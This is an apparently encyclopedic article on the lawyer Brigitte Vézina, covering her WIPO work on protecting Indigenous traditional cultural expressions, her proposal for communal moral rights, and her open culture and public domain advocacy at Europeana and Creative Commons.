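# Brigitte Vézina: Career and Work from WIPO to Creative Commons

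## Who is Brigitte Vézina, and what did she do at WIPO?

Brigitte Vézina is a Quebec-qualified lawyer who specialises in copyright and culture. She spent ten years as a lawyer at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, where she worked on ways for Indigenous peoples and local communities to control what outsiders do with their songs, dances and designs. She then worked as an independent consultant, and now directs policy at Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the Creative Commons licences, which are standard public licences that copyright holders use to let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions, such as naming the author. Much of her work there has gone into persuading museums, libraries and archives to let everyone use their collections, which seems, at least on the surface, to conflict with her work at WIPO.

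### Career and job titles

Creative Commons listed her as Director of Policy in November 2026. In 2021, the programme of the CC Global Summit, the organisation's own conference, listed her as Director of Policy, Open Culture and GLAM (galleries, libraries, archives and museums). By 2024, the speaker page *Brigitte Vézina* for Wikimania, the Wikipedia movement's annual conference, gave her title as director of policy and open culture, which she kept until spring 2026. Open culture is the practice of putting digitised heritage online for anyone to use and reuse.

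Creative Commons seems to have given no reason for dropping those words. The most likely explanation is a reorganisation that had little to do with her personally. Her colleague Dee Harris, listed as Director of Open Culture Storytelling on an earlier Creative Commons staff list, is now Director of Communications and Engagement. In November 2026 Vézina published *Five Years of CC's Open Culture Program* (2026), a retrospective on the grant-funded programme she had run, and wrote of one chapter closing and another opening. This fits a change of titles at the end of a grant, but that explanation is an inference.

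Creative Commons' staff biography, *Brigitte Vézina*, lists a bachelor's degree in law from the Université de Montréal, a master's in law from Georgetown University in Washington, and membership of the Bar of Quebec since 2003. The exact dates of her jobs come from The Org's *Brigitte Vézina*, a profile on a website that aggregates staff information from many companies, and such profiles can be wrong. Other sources support the main outline of her career, including European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, which names her consultancy.

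| Dates according to The Org | Post | Support elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| May 2003 to June 2004 | Lawyer at the firm ROBIC | None |
| October 2005 to June 2006 | Consultant at UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture | None |
| July 2006 to September 2016 | Legal officer at WIPO | Creative Commons confirms the post and the decade |
| From September 2016 | Consultant, trading as CultureBridge | European Internet Forum confirms the name |
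| From April 2017 | Fellow of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank | Creative Commons confirms the fellowship |
| From January 2020 | Policy manager, later director, at Creative Commons | Creative Commons confirms the directorship |

The ROBIC and UNESCO entries are plausible but unconfirmed. A first job at a law firm in 2003 would match her admission to the Bar that year.

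### What copyright covers, and what it leaves out

Most of what Vézina did at WIPO concerned a gap in copyright law, and the gap makes sense only against the ordinary rules.

Copyright gives the creator of an original work, such as a novel, a song or a photograph, control over copying, publishing, performing and adapting it. The right arises automatically, without registration, although some countries protect a work only once it exists in a fixed form, such as a recording or written notation of a dance. A painter who sells a canvas keeps the copyright in the picture unless she signs it away. Copyright usually lasts until 50 years after the creator's death, and in many countries 70 years or more. It covers a particular expression, not the style or idea behind it. WIPO's *Intellectual Property and Folk, Arts and Cultural Festivals* (2018), a practical guide that Vézina drafted, uses pointillism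 as an example. Copyright could protect Georges Seurat's paintings, but he could not have used it to stop other painters from building pictures out of small dots of colour.

Many countries also recognize moral rights, the part of copyright that protects an author's personal tie to a work. An author can insist on credit and object to changes that would harm her honour or reputation. A theatre company that adds music to a play, or moves its setting from an ancient village to a modern city, may violate the playwright's moral rights. In some countries, authors cannot waive or transfer these rights.

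The public domain consists of material that copyright does not protect, either because the term has expired or because the law never applied. As far as copyright is concerned, anyone may use it without permission.

Traditional cultural expressions are the songs, dances, designs, stories, crafts and ceremonies through which a community expresses its traditional culture. Copyright suits them poorly because it is based on authorship, and nobody can name the author of a dance that a community has shaped over many generations. The term of protection runs from the author's death, so even if records named a composer who lived in 1750, protection would have ended long ago. Copyright is also designed for ownership by an individual or a company, whereas a clan may hold a design in common, with its own customary rules about who may paint it and when.

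So conventional law generally treats this material as public domain. WIPO acknowledges in the guide that Indigenous peoples and others dispute this. People sometimes compare traditional cultural expressions to orphan works, which are still in copyright but whose owners can't be found. WIPO argues against the comparison because most traditional cultural expressions never had an owner or a period of protection, as orphan works did. A community may reasonably object to its ceremonial song being called public domain, on the grounds that the song never received the protection that supposedly expired.

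New works based on a tradition, such as a film of a ceremony, a modern arrangement of a folk song or a photograph of a costume, do get copyright. In one respect this makes matters worse, because the right normally goes to whoever made the new work, who may well be an outsider. Two WIPO treaties, of 1996 and 2012, add a little protection by giving rights to people who perform folklore, but not to the community whose song or dance it is.

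### A lawyer in the secretariat

In 2000, WIPO's member states set up the Intergovernmental Committee on Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources, Traditional Knowledge and Folklore to work on this problem. Traditional knowledge here means know-how, skills and practices that a community develops and passes on, such as medicinal or farming knowledge; "folklore" is an older word for traditional cultural expressions. The subject goes back further. *Traditional Cultural Expressions and International Intellectual Property Law* recounts that WIPO's predecessor and UNESCO held a study meeting in Brazzaville in 1963 to assist African states, which had no copyright laws in force after decolonisation. Western countries that exported books and music wanted those states to pass such laws and join the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty.

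The best primary evidence of Vézina's role is WIPO's *Second Provisional List of Participants* (2010), which covers a working group that the committee held in Geneva from 19 to 23 July 2010. The participants included state delegates, many of them from copyright offices, culture ministries and diplomatic missions, as well as intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental observers ranging from the Tulalip Tribes to the international federation of the record industry. Vézina is one of 13 people listed from WIPO, and her title is Legal Officer in the Traditional Creativity, Cultural Expressions and Cultural Heritage Section. The section may have been small, since the list includes only two others from it, a counsellor and a consultant.

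Only the states decide in a negotiation of this kind. The secretariat's lawyers, including Vézina, prepare working documents, explain how existing treaties apply, help turn delegates' proposals into draft wording and keep the record. They do this for every side and are not supposed to push a position of their own. Wend Wendland, who directed Vézina's division, also served as the committee's secretary, according to American University Washington College of Law's *Professor Wend Wendland to Deliver 14th Peter A. Jaszi Distinguished Lecture*. Official papers go out in the secretariat's name, so an outsider cannot tell which paragraphs Vézina wrote. It would be a mistake to credit her with the committee's drafts or hold her responsible for its pace.

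The committee worked slowly, producing its first treaty, on genetic resources and the traditional knowledge connected with them, in 2024, some eight years after she left. When the Centre for Knowledge Governance announced a lecture by Wendland on the treaty for September 2025, few countries had ratified it, some had begun to resist it, and protection for traditional cultural expressions was still a topic for the future.

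### The festivals guide

WIPO staff also gave practical advice to people who could not wait for a treaty. In February 2012, Vézina published an article on arts festivals in *WIPO Magazine* (Vézina, 2012). She wrote it while WIPO was advising the organisers of the Festival of Pacific Arts, due to be held in the Solomon Islands that July. Her examples of misuse were shops selling postcards of a sacred dance, a designer's boutique stocking replicas of dance costumes made with ancestral weaving methods, and contemporary dancers using a group's face painting out of context. Copyright helps with some of this, but she argued that organisers also need other measures, because some works do not qualify for copyright on account of "their traditional character".

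The article grew into the guide, which WIPO first published in 2014 and reissued in 2018. The preliminary pages name Vézina as its principal drafter and editor. Several passages of the 2012 article reappear in the guide almost word for word, which supports that credit. The preliminary pages also acknowledge three outside reviewers and an earlier WIPO publication by Terri Janke on the Solomon Islands festival. The 2018 edition carries a Creative Commons licence, so anyone may copy, translate or adapt it, even commercially, with acknowledgement.

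WIPO sorts an organiser's tasks into three groups. The first concerns the festival's own property. WIPO advises organisers to survey what they own, register the festival's name as a trademark, secure a web address and license their posters and recordings. These measures can work well. The Roskilde and Glastonbury festivals used WIPO's dispute service, in 2004 and 2005, to recover web addresses that other people had registered in their names. The second group concerns other people's property, the songs, plays and films on the programme, for which somebody has to obtain permission in advance. The third concerns the cultural and customary interests of participants. The law often provides nothing to register or license here, so WIPO recommends guidelines, contracts and notices.

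A case from Australia, which the guide takes from an earlier study by Janke, shows why. In 1995 a commercial photographer took a picture of the Wik Apalech dancers at the Laura Aboriginal Dance and Cultural Festival, where Indigenous dancers perform their communities' traditional dances. The dancers were dressed for ceremony in body paint and feathered headdresses. Three years later they learned that the picture had been used on CDs, cassettes, postcards and a website without anyone asking them. Under Wik customary law only people of the relevant status may circulate such material, and the dancers found the products offensive. They set out to stop the products from being made and to have the pictures removed from the website.

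Copyright protected the photograph, and the right in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer rather than to the dancers in it. The dance was too old and too collective to have an owner in copyright law. Performers' rights mostly concern sound recordings and film, so they did not cover a still picture. In many countries a person can object to the commercial use of her own image, and according to another part of the guide organisers need permission for such use, but Australian law has no general right of that kind. An image right would also have covered only part of the complaint. The dancers objected that strangers were circulating ceremonial material without the standing to do so, which violates a community's rules as much as it injures the people in the picture. According to the guide, they could rely only on the manufacturer's good faith.

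In 1999 the festival's organisers responded by adopting a written contract for all photography and filming, under which photographers must obtain the performers' consent beforehand and accept conditions on commercial work. The photographer still owns the copyright in the picture but has promised not to use it in certain ways. A festival can require that promise because it controls entry. Similarly, the Festival of Pacific Arts in 2012 required every journalist to attend a briefing and register before receiving a media card.

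This advice is sensible, but the guide only partly spells out its limits. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a photographer breaks his promise and sells the picture to a postcard company that knew nothing of the agreement, the festival has a claim against the photographer but quite possibly none against the company, whereas copyright would bind both. Notices are weaker still. They can amount to a contract if they are worded that way and visitors see them, but WIPO declines responsibility for whether its own sample notices are enforceable. One sample is a disclaimer in which a festival denies liability for anyone's unauthorised use of traditional material, "including sacred material". A cautious lawyer would include it, but it would mean that the festival, which is best placed to protect the dancers, had declined in writing to take responsibility if that protection failed.

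The guide also recommends more restraint than the law requires. It explains that copyright never protects a style, but adds that, as a matter of best practice, nobody should copy a culturally sensitive traditional style without permission from a representative of the community. This is an ethical claim, and about as close to advocacy as a secretariat publication can come. Elsewhere the text is hedged, as writing for governments that disagree tends to be. Even the glossary includes a warning that its definitions imply no consensus among WIPO's member states.

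Vézina left WIPO in 2016, in September according to The Org. Her later papers on cultural appropriation and moral rights address the same gap in the law, but under her own name and without the disclaimers.

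## How does she think the law should protect Indigenous cultural expressions?

Vézina wants governments to agree on a new kind of moral right, held by a community instead of an author, so that Indigenous peoples can insist on credit for their traditional cultural expressions and object to degrading uses of them. She made the case in two papers for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), the Canadian think tank where she is a fellow. *Curbing Cultural Appropriation in the Fashion Industry* (2019) examines the problem in fashion, and *Ensuring Respect for Indigenous Cultures* (2020) sets out her remedy. She was working for Creative Commons by the time of the second paper, and added a note that the views in it were her own.

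### What counts as cultural appropriation

In August 2019 Vézina condensed the first paper into an article for *WIPO Magazine*, *Curbing cultural appropriation in the fashion industry with intellectual property*. In it, she calls cultural appropriation "a murky concept" but defines it as someone from a relatively dominant culture taking a traditional cultural expression and repurposing it in a different context, without authorisation, acknowledgement "and/or" compensation, in a way that harms the people who hold it.

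Each element of the definition narrows what counts as appropriation. The reference to dominance excludes borrowing between equals. The change of context distinguishes a pattern worn in a ceremony from the same pattern on sportswear. The element about permission is vague, because "and/or" leaves open whether a designer who credits a community but pays it nothing has done enough. Harm is the most important element, because Vézina also thinks that much cultural borrowing is harmless and that fashion thrives on it. Yet she sometimes leaves harm out. According to *Tougher laws needed to police cultural appropriation in fashion, study says*, a report in the newspaper Two Row Times, she identified three characteristics: a change of cultural context, an imbalance of power, and no involvement by the holders. Under that definition, any borrowing by a powerful company without consulting the holders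 would count, even if it was harmless. The longer definition is better, although it requires someone to decide what counts as harm.

Such disputes usually end with the company withdrawing the product and apologising, as two of her examples show. In 2013 Nike printed patterns from the pe'a, the traditional tattoo of Samoan men, on women's workout leggings, which it withdrew after a public outcry. In 2015 the British label KTZ copied a traditional Inuit parka design onto a men's sweater that cost more than $700. KTZ offered the Inuit community no money.

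Vézina concludes from these cases that a new law is needed. She told Two Row Times that everything depends on social pressure "because the legal basis does not exist". Protest can get a product off the shelves, but it gives a community no claim to compensation and has to start again each time. In May 2019, Nike announced a shoe with mola patterns from the Guna people of Panama, which it wrongly credited to Puerto Rican culture. It cancelled the launch only after Guna representatives objected.

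For designers working under present law, Vézina offers four principles:

1. Understand and respect the people who hold the expression.
2. Transform and reinterpret it respectfully.
3. Acknowledge the holders.
4. Ask for their authorisation and, where possible, work with them.

The Brazilian label Osklen did most of this for its spring 2016 collection, which drew on the tattoos and fabrics of the Ashaninka people of the Amazon. It asked permission and paid the equivalent of $50,000, part of which funded a school. In 2019 Canada Goose sold parkas designed by 14 Inuit seamstresses, with the proceeds intended for the national Inuit organisation.

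The second principle is awkward because a community may object to the transformation itself. Nike, for example, did transform the pe'a. The principle therefore depends on the word "respectfully", and the only reliable way to find out what that means is to follow the fourth principle and ask the community. Because the principles are voluntary, companies can also abandon them when they lose interest. Vézina's article of 29 August 2019 cited a Dior collection made with an Ivorian fabric company as a sign of growing awareness in fashion. Within about a week, Dior pulled a film for its perfume Sauvage after complaints that it demeaned Native Americans. Vézina's second paper cites the film as an example of disrespect.

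### The haka and the Olympic Museum

Vézina opens the second paper with two disputes. In 2006 Fiat advertised a car with women performing Ka Mate, a Māori haka (a chant with dance) intended only for men. Fiat did not ask permission, and it neither credited nor paid Māori. The New Zealand government asked it either to use a Māori group or to have the actresses perform a haka composed for women. Fiat refused and kept showing the advertisement.

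A few years earlier, for an exhibition linked to the 2000 Sydney Games, the Olympic Museum in Lausanne had put three Aboriginal artworks on its website and let visitors download them as computer wallpaper. It had not asked the artists, who were offended because the works carried sacred knowledge about their land. They complained of copyright infringement, including a violation of their moral rights, and the museum settled by removing the images, paying damages and sending an apology signed by Juan Antonio Samaranch, the president of its foundation.

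Vézina attributes the difference to copyright. The Aboriginal artists had created works that copyright covered. Te Rauparaha, the Ngāti Toa chief who composed Ka Mate, died in 1849, so his descendants had no copyright claim.

The comparison is a good illustration but not quite a proof. No court ruled on the museum's conduct, and an Olympic institution may have had its own reasons to avoid a quarrel with Aboriginal artists. Nike backed down without facing a copyright claim of this kind. The comparison does show that a legal claim gives people bargaining power when the other side is willing to endure bad publicity, as Fiat was. Ka Mate is also unusual because its composer is known. A longer term of protection might have been enough for Ngāti Toa, but it wouldn't help protect a dance with no known author.

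### What each right would do

Moral rights seem a natural model because many of the grievances are more about respect than money. The Berne Convention requires two moral rights, attribution and integrity. Vézina recounts that governments also considered rights of disclosure and withdrawal in 1928 but could not agree on them.

Attribution would address the complaint that outsiders use a culture without naming it, or name the wrong one. The group Deep Forest, for example, referred on its album to the music of Central African Pygmies, but its hit "Sweet Lullaby" used a recording of a woman from Solomon Islands. Vézina had already discussed that case in "Are they in or are they out?", a chapter on traditional cultural expressions and the public domain in a 2012 book about trade in Indigenous heritage. She adds that if communities had a right to attribution, buyers would know from a missing credit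 that the community had no part in a product. That seems optimistic, since a missing credit could equally mean that the maker had ignored the law.

A right of integrity would let a community object to degrading treatment of its cultural expressions. In the Australian case *Milpurrurru v Indofurn*, Aboriginal artists sued over imported carpets that carried their designs. The court awarded them substantial damages and an injunction, but only for unauthorised copying. They could not sue over the insult of people walking on the designs, because Australia did not introduce moral rights until 2000.

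Vézina would protect secret and sacred material with a right of disclosure, which is the right to decide whether something becomes public. Her example is a private Pueblo ritual in New Mexico in 1984. The participants had to perform it outdoors. They controlled visitors and photography, but someone photographed the ritual from an airplane, and a local newspaper printed a picture with a caption calling it a "pow-wow". The festival contracts that Vézina recommended while at WIPO would not have helped, because the photographer never entered the event and so had not agreed to any terms. A right of disclosure would apply even without an agreement. Vézina acknowledges a drawback with the example of Franz Kafka, whose novel *The Trial* reached readers only because his executor disobeyed his order to destroy his unpublished manuscripts.

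Existing moral rights rarely help with any of this, because they generally attach only to works that qualify for copyright. Copyright requires originality, which is not the aim of a community that values handing a design down faithfully. Some artists also don't want to be called authors. Vézina explains that Indigenous people in the Kimberley region of Australia believe the Wandjina, spirits of cloud and rain, create the Wandjina paintings themselves.

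Even when a work qualifies for copyright, the artist owns the right, not the clan. Terry Yumbulul had his clan's authority to make a sacred object, the Morning Star Pole, and he upset the clan by licensing the Reserve Bank of Australia to reproduce one on a banknote. The court found that Yumbulul alone owned the copyright and had consented, but it conceded that the result was unsatisfactory. In the later *Bulun Bulun* case, a court held that an artist owed his community a duty not to exploit his painting in ways that broke its customary law, but it gave the community no copyright of its own.

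### The instrument she proposes

Vézina draws on two national experiments. In 2003 Australia drafted a bill on Indigenous communal moral rights, but it covered only works still in copyright and gave a community rights only if it had signed an agreement. The bill never became law, and Vézina notes that it would not have protected ancient rock paintings or unrecorded oral histories. In 2014 New Zealand passed a law covering only the haka Ka Mate. Certain uses, including commercial ones, must carry a statement that Te Rauparaha composed it and was a chief of Ngāti Toa.

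Vézina thinks the New Zealand act shows that an international version is possible. The act is weak evidence for this, because one government passed it for one haka with a known composer and recognised guardians. The duty she describes also requires only credit, so Fiat could have met it by adding a line of text under the same advertisement.

Her own proposal goes further. It is a *sui generis* regime, meaning a set of rules made specially for this subject.

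| | Ordinary moral rights | Vézina's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Usually an identifiable individual | The community as a whole |
| Material | Works that copyright covers | Expressions with which a community has a current and significant relationship |
| Rights | Attribution and integrity; some countries add disclosure and withdrawal | Attribution and integrity at least; possibly disclosure and withdrawal |
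| Duration | At least the author's lifetime; perpetual in France and some other countries | As long as somebody acts as guardian |
| Waiver | Possible in Canada, the UK and the US, but not in France or Australia | Possibly allowed |

The rights would not require registration and would apply only against outsiders, so customary use within the community would not be affected. Courts could award damages, stop a use, or order remedies from customary law, such as a public apology or the gift of a song. Vézina bases this protection on guardianship instead of ownership, so a community would not have to show that an expression is unique to it or free of outside influence. The Mixe people of Mexico, for instance, could claim a connection with embroidery that adopted European elements after the Spanish conquest.

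Waivers would let a community approve a film or a clothing line so that both sides could proceed with confidence, but they are risky. Vézina notes that a waiver can be irreversible, and a community short of money might sign away the protection the treaty was meant to give it.

### Objections and replies

A right to object to disrespect would also restrict what other people can say, so Vézina would allow exceptions for news reporting, commentary, quotation, parody, research and cultural preservation. She does not want these interpreted so broadly that they weaken the rights, but her own examples show how hard that balance is. She lists a haka performed to the song "Macarena" as a misuse, but it parodied New Zealand's rugby team, so a parody exception might well permit it. The newspaper that printed the Pueblo photograph could have claimed to be reporting news. This is the least finished part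 of her proposal, and she admits that the tensions would have to be worked out over time.

Vézina thinks no use is offensive in itself, so a court should look at the facts of each case and consider both the community's view and an objective assessment. She concedes that this makes outcomes harder to predict, but says "flexibility trumps these concerns". She doesn't settle what should happen when the community is offended and the judge sees no harm, which is the kind of dispute most likely to reach a court. Outcomes under ordinary moral rights can also be hard to predict. Few people would have predicted from the wording of the statute that a Canadian sculptor would succeed in stopping a shopping mall from putting Christmas ribbons on his sculptures of geese.

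It can be unclear who can permit the use of a traditional design, because several peoples may share it, or members of one people may disagree about its use. Vézina would let each community decide under its customary law who exercises the rights, or set up a trust or association to hold them. She also wants procedures for settling disputes between communities. This approach respects self-government, but a designer in Paris still wouldn't know whose permission is enough. A public register would help, but making rights depend on registration would repeat a fault of the Australian bill, which burdened communities with paperwork.

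The most serious objection concerns the public domain. Copyright expires so that everyone can eventually build on a work, whereas the right Vézina proposes could last indefinitely and would cover songs and designs that outsiders have long been free to use. Responding to a 2011 WIPO draft, American libraries worried that such protection would hinder their efforts to make information available. Vézina, citing her 2012 chapter, answers that a public domain seems incompatible with the wishes of peoples who mean to pass on their culture without ever giving up control of it. She also denies that protection would be everlasting, since it would end once nobody acted as guardian, though for a living culture that may never happen.

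The public would lose little from a right of attribution, because anyone could still sing a community's song. A right of integrity would rule out some uses. A right of withdrawal would let a community take back material already in circulation, which is hard to reconcile with having a public domain at all. The proposal would be easier to defend if she limited withdrawal to material that outsiders had made public without consent.

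Other scholars doubt that international law is the right way to protect this heritage. Polymenopoulou, in *Indigenous Cultural Heritage and Artistic Expressions*, is sceptical that international norms and processes suit the task, and writes of "localizing" intellectual property claims instead. Anderson (2004), in *The Politics of Indigenous Knowledge*, used the Australian bill to show a related problem, that international discussions draw on national developments but remain distant from the local politics behind them. Vézina does the same when she builds a global model from two national experiments. Her best reply is that both her opening cases crossed borders, and New Zealand's parliament cannot make rules for Italian television. Still, a treaty helps only if states can agree on one, and their record so far supports the sceptics.

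### The WIPO negotiations in late 2026

Vézina designed her proposal to fit the draft articles on traditional cultural expressions that WIPO's member states are negotiating. As she points out, a collective moral right is an old idea at WIPO. Model provisions that WIPO and UNESCO published in 1982 already required publications to name the community or place an expression came from. States have since moved towards a "tiered approach", with the strongest rights for secret and sacred material and something closer to moral rights for expressions that are widely known but still linked to a particular people. The draft articles already contained several competing versions of Vézina's main idea, and her proposal was largely an attempt to tidy them up.

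There is still no treaty on traditional cultural expressions. A separate 2024 treaty requires patent applicants to disclose where genetic resources and the traditional knowledge connected with them came from, but it would not have helped the Samoans, the Inuit or Ngāti Toa.

The committee met from 4 to 13 March 2026, according to WIPO's *IGC 52 Summary* (2026). Third World Network (2026), a research and advocacy group for developing countries, reports that delegates negotiated over the objectives and scope of protection, who should benefit and which expressions should qualify. They reached no consensus and sent the drafts to the next session unchanged. In 2020, Vézina had called the committee "extremely polarized" on much the same questions.

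States also disagree about what they are trying to produce. The committee's current mandate is to seek agreement on one or more legal instruments "without prejudging the nature of outcome(s)", as quoted by Open AIR, a research network on innovation in Africa. The European Union (2025) wants anything the committee produces to be non-binding, which would leave a company like Fiat as free to refuse as it was in 2006. The United States and Japan proposed a survey of national laws, which other delegations feared would cause delay, according to *WIPO IGC seeks progress on Traditional Knowledge, Cultural Expressions*, a report from the Centre for Knowledge Governance. In July 2026, the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International argued in *WIPO General Assembly 2026* that separate instruments for traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions would be more manageable.

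The committee met again in September, when WHO (2026) held a side event on traditional medicine. WIPO's work programme for the committee includes three sessions in 2026 and 2027, so one remains before the committee's mandate ends.

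## What has she done for open access to cultural heritage at Europeana and Creative Commons?

Since leaving WIPO, Vézina has mostly argued for keeping the public domain open. She believes museums and governments should not put new restrictions on a work once its copyright has ended. Two clients of her consultancy already promoted open access, and she has worked on it as a Creative Commons staff member since 2020.

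### Consulting for Europeana and SPARC Europe

Her consultancy, CultureBridge, advised on copyright and access to knowledge. According to Creative Commons, its clients included Europeana, the EU-funded platform for digitised heritage, and SPARC Europe, which promotes open access to research. The subject and dates of her advice to Europeana do not seem to be public, and there is no sign that she held a staff post there. Europeana's 2026 plan for a network of copyright specialists lists her on the steering group as Creative Commons' representative.

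Vézina's work for SPARC Europe led to a study of publishers' copyright and licensing policies. Morrison, Secker and colleagues (2020), in *Open Access*, credit her with designing the research and writing the first draft as SPARC Europe's policy adviser. She is the third of five authors. Her co-author Labastida (2020), in slides also titled *Open Access*, says that Chris Morrison and Jane Secker took over in spring 2020. By then Vézina had joined Creative Commons, as its *Welcome Our Newest Staff Members!* (2020) shows, so she probably did her part in 2019 or the first weeks of 2020.

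The study examined how far journals let researchers share their own articles. It covered the policies of 10 large publishers, and 7,106 European journals in a directory of open access titles. Five of the 10 publishers required authors in subscription journals to hand over their copyright, and four had different rules for different journals. Only Sage let authors keep copyright in all its titles, but it took an exclusive licence that left them little more freedom. All 10 let authors post a version of a subscription article in a public repository, sometimes after a delay of up to three years. None said that authors could do so under CC BY, the Creative Commons licence that allows any reuse with credit.

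Among the open access journals, 45.5% used CC BY, and 40.6% met the copyright and licensing terms of Plan S, a set of requirements from research funders. The second figure may be too low, because the directory recorded only the strictest licence each journal used. It also depends on the share of journals in which authors keep copyright, which Morrison and colleagues report inconsistently. They give 59.8%, but the categories in a later breakdown add up to 39.8%. Someone seems to have swapped the labels. The higher number is more plausible, since publishers that use CC BY usually leave copyright with the author, but if it were wrong, the Plan S share would fall to about 8%. Morrison and Secker, not Vézina, collected the final data and drafted these findings. A publishing representative disputed the conclusions, saying publishers were "highly supportive" of open access, according to Research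 Professional News' *Representative rebuffs conclusions, saying publishers are 'highly supportive' of open access*.

### When a museum photographs an old painting

Her heritage work starts from a legal problem. Suppose a museum owns a portrait from 1650, takes an accurate photograph of it and puts the photograph online with a copyright notice. The portrait is in the public domain, but if the notice is valid, a publisher who wants to print the portrait needs the museum's permission to use the photograph. The publisher can't easily take another one, because the museum controls access to the portrait. A new right in the photograph therefore gives the museum much of the control that copyright in the portrait would have given it.

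In some EU countries such a notice used to be valid, because their laws gave photographers a lesser right, called a related right, even in unoriginal photographs. Article 14 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive ended this for visual art. Once copyright in a work has expired, a reproduction of it gets neither copyright nor a related right, unless the reproduction is original enough to be its author's "own intellectual creation". A photographer who tries to match the portrait's colours exactly does not meet that test, though one who lights it strangely and adds other objects to the scene might.

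Governments have applied Article 14 unevenly. *Article 14 and the public domain* (Wallace, 2024) compares their laws for a Europeana task force to which Vézina also belonged. Germany applies the rule even to photographs that museums took before the reform, whereas Finland applies it only to those taken after 3 April 2023. A museum's 2010 photograph of an old painting could therefore be free to use in Germany but still carry a related right in Finland. Sweden extended the rule from visual art to all works of art. Belgium, France and the Netherlands, among others, passed no provision for it, and Belgium explained that its law already required originality.

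The wording also leaves gaps. It refers to works whose term of protection "has expired", but Leonardo da Vinci's paintings never had one. Maps, manuscripts and sound recordings may not count as "visual art". Even where the article clearly applies, it only prevents the museum from claiming a right in the photograph, and the museum does not have to publish the file or make it large enough to print.

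### The review of Europeana's charter

In 2010 Europeana adopted a Public Domain Charter, a non-binding statement that public domain works should stay in the public domain after digitisation. The task force began a review of it in early 2024. Vézina and Maarten Zeinstra, an intellectual property lawyer, presented the main problems at an open session in June and wrote up the results. Europeana adopted a new charter that December. The charter was a group effort, but the review is credited to Vézina and Zeinstra and is the best guide to her views on the public domain in Europe.

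In *Review of the Europeana Public Domain Charter*, Zeinstra and Vézina (2024) count over 12 million objects on Europeana with a public domain label, about a fifth of the collections. Many other objects carry a licence that wrongly implies copyright. Some institutions apply these licences because they don't understand the law, and others because they want to control reuse or insist on credit. Zeinstra and Vézina say that a demand for credit has no legal force once a work is in the public domain, although they note that some countries give authors a perpetual right to it. They want institutions to treat every faithful reproduction as free, whether or not Article 14 covers it. In February 2024, Creative Commons published guidelines on how museums that want credit can encourage users to give it.

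Zeinstra and Vézina also object to rights that begin, or continue, after copyright has ended. Under EU law, whoever first lawfully publishes an unpublished work that is already in the public domain gets 25 years of control over it. They cite the Nebra Sky Disc, a Bronze Age object from Germany, as an example of the trouble this causes. In Bulgaria, an author's right to object to harmful changes never ends, and a state body exercises it. A publisher there faced a penalty for adapting a national classic without first asking the culture ministry, though apparently no one had shown that the author's reputation was harmed.

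The Bulgarian example is awkward for Vézina because the right of integrity she proposes for Indigenous peoples could also last indefinitely. She would give it to a living community instead of a ministry, but the Bulgarian publisher's experience still shows how officials can turn a permanent right into a routine requirement to get permission.

### Fees, and what museums would lose

Several European countries restrict old works through heritage law instead of copyright. Zeinstra and Vézina list Bulgaria, France, Greece, Italy and Portugal as charging for commercial use of state-owned works, including their digital reproductions. In 2022 the Uffizi in Florence took legal action against the fashion designer Jean Paul Gaultier for using Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* without paying. A Venice museum sued the puzzle maker Ravensburger over Leonardo's *Vitruvian Man*.

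COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and has Creative Commons as a member, argues in *Policy paper #20 on the right to use Public Domain heritage* that these laws are incompatible with Article 14. The argument is reasonable but might not succeed, because Article 14 mentions only copyright and related rights, and a government can say that its heritage fee is neither. Wallace treats the fees as a separate restriction that can apply even when the photograph itself is free of copyright.

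Zeinstra and Vézina argue that the harm to people who lose access to culture and knowledge probably outweighs any revenue from charging for images. They also deny that commercial reuse necessarily degrades a work, and argue that it can keep old art relevant. The argument for fees is that someone has to pay for photography, cataloguing and servers, and a museum that gives away its best images has less to sell to publishers and advertisers.

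They offer no figures for the income or the public's loss, so the comparison is a judgement. It is plausible, because a fee deters some uses that would have earned the museum nothing anyway, such as a teacher's booklet or a small publisher's cover. But even if the public gains more than the museum loses, the museum still has to replace the lost income. The argument therefore works better as a reason for governments to fund digitisation than as reassurance for a museum director who has to find the money this year.

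### The open culture programme

At Creative Commons, Vézina ran the Open Culture Program, which aimed to persuade institutions to open their collections and governments to make that easier. According to COMMUNIA's profile of her, she also works on heritage policy there. The programme recorded an interview series, Open Culture Voices, held public webinars and published policy papers. In one of these papers, *Towards Better Sharing of Cultural Heritage* (2024), Creative Commons calls on policymakers to act and blames inadequate or unclear copyright laws for many of the barriers around heritage.

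Some of those barriers concern works still in copyright. For example, a library that owns a decaying film may need permission to make a preservation copy. In spring 2024, Creative Commons took part in talks at WIPO's copyright committee about exceptions that let heritage institutions use protected works without permission. Vézina, who had earlier served WIPO's member states as a member of its secretariat, reported on the session for Creative Commons, which had its own position on the issue.

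Creative Commons' *Don't Be a Dinosaur; or, The Benefits of Open Culture* (2024) makes the programme's fullest case for openness. It uses "open" to mean free of charge and with few or no copyright restrictions, for anyone and any purpose. When collections are closed, scholars cannot freely reuse heritage in their research and artists cannot remix it. Opening collections makes the material easier to find, brings it to more varied audiences and can help it survive in digital form, according to the launch post, Creative Commons' *What are the Benefits of Open Culture?* (2024).

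These benefits are believable, but the report draws them from the Open Culture Voices interviews. Interviews are a good way to learn what practitioners have seen, but they can't show how often it happens or what an average museum would spend to get the same result.

Vézina also wanted a change in EU law. In December 2023 COMMUNIA asked the European Commission and Parliament to consider a Digital Knowledge Act, and she explained her employer's support in *CC Supports a new Digital Knowledge Act for Europe* (2024). According to COMMUNIA's *A Digital Knowledge Act for Europe* (2024), the aim is for libraries, archives, universities and similar institutions to offer the same services online as they do offline. For instance, a reader can consult a book in a library, but the library may not be able to show it to her online at home.

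COMMUNIA launched the detailed proposal on 2 October 2024. It had four parts: protecting the public domain, unlocking research, helping institutions adapt to digital work and shielding them from legal risk. According to EIFL's *A Digital Knowledge Act for Europe*, Vézina presented the first part, on legal barriers to using images of paintings, sculptures and other objects that are out of copyright. Although this was a campaigners' proposal and not a bill, legislation seems the right approach to heritage fees because it could prohibit them directly instead of leaving courts to decide how far Article 14 applies.

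### Whose culture is it to open?

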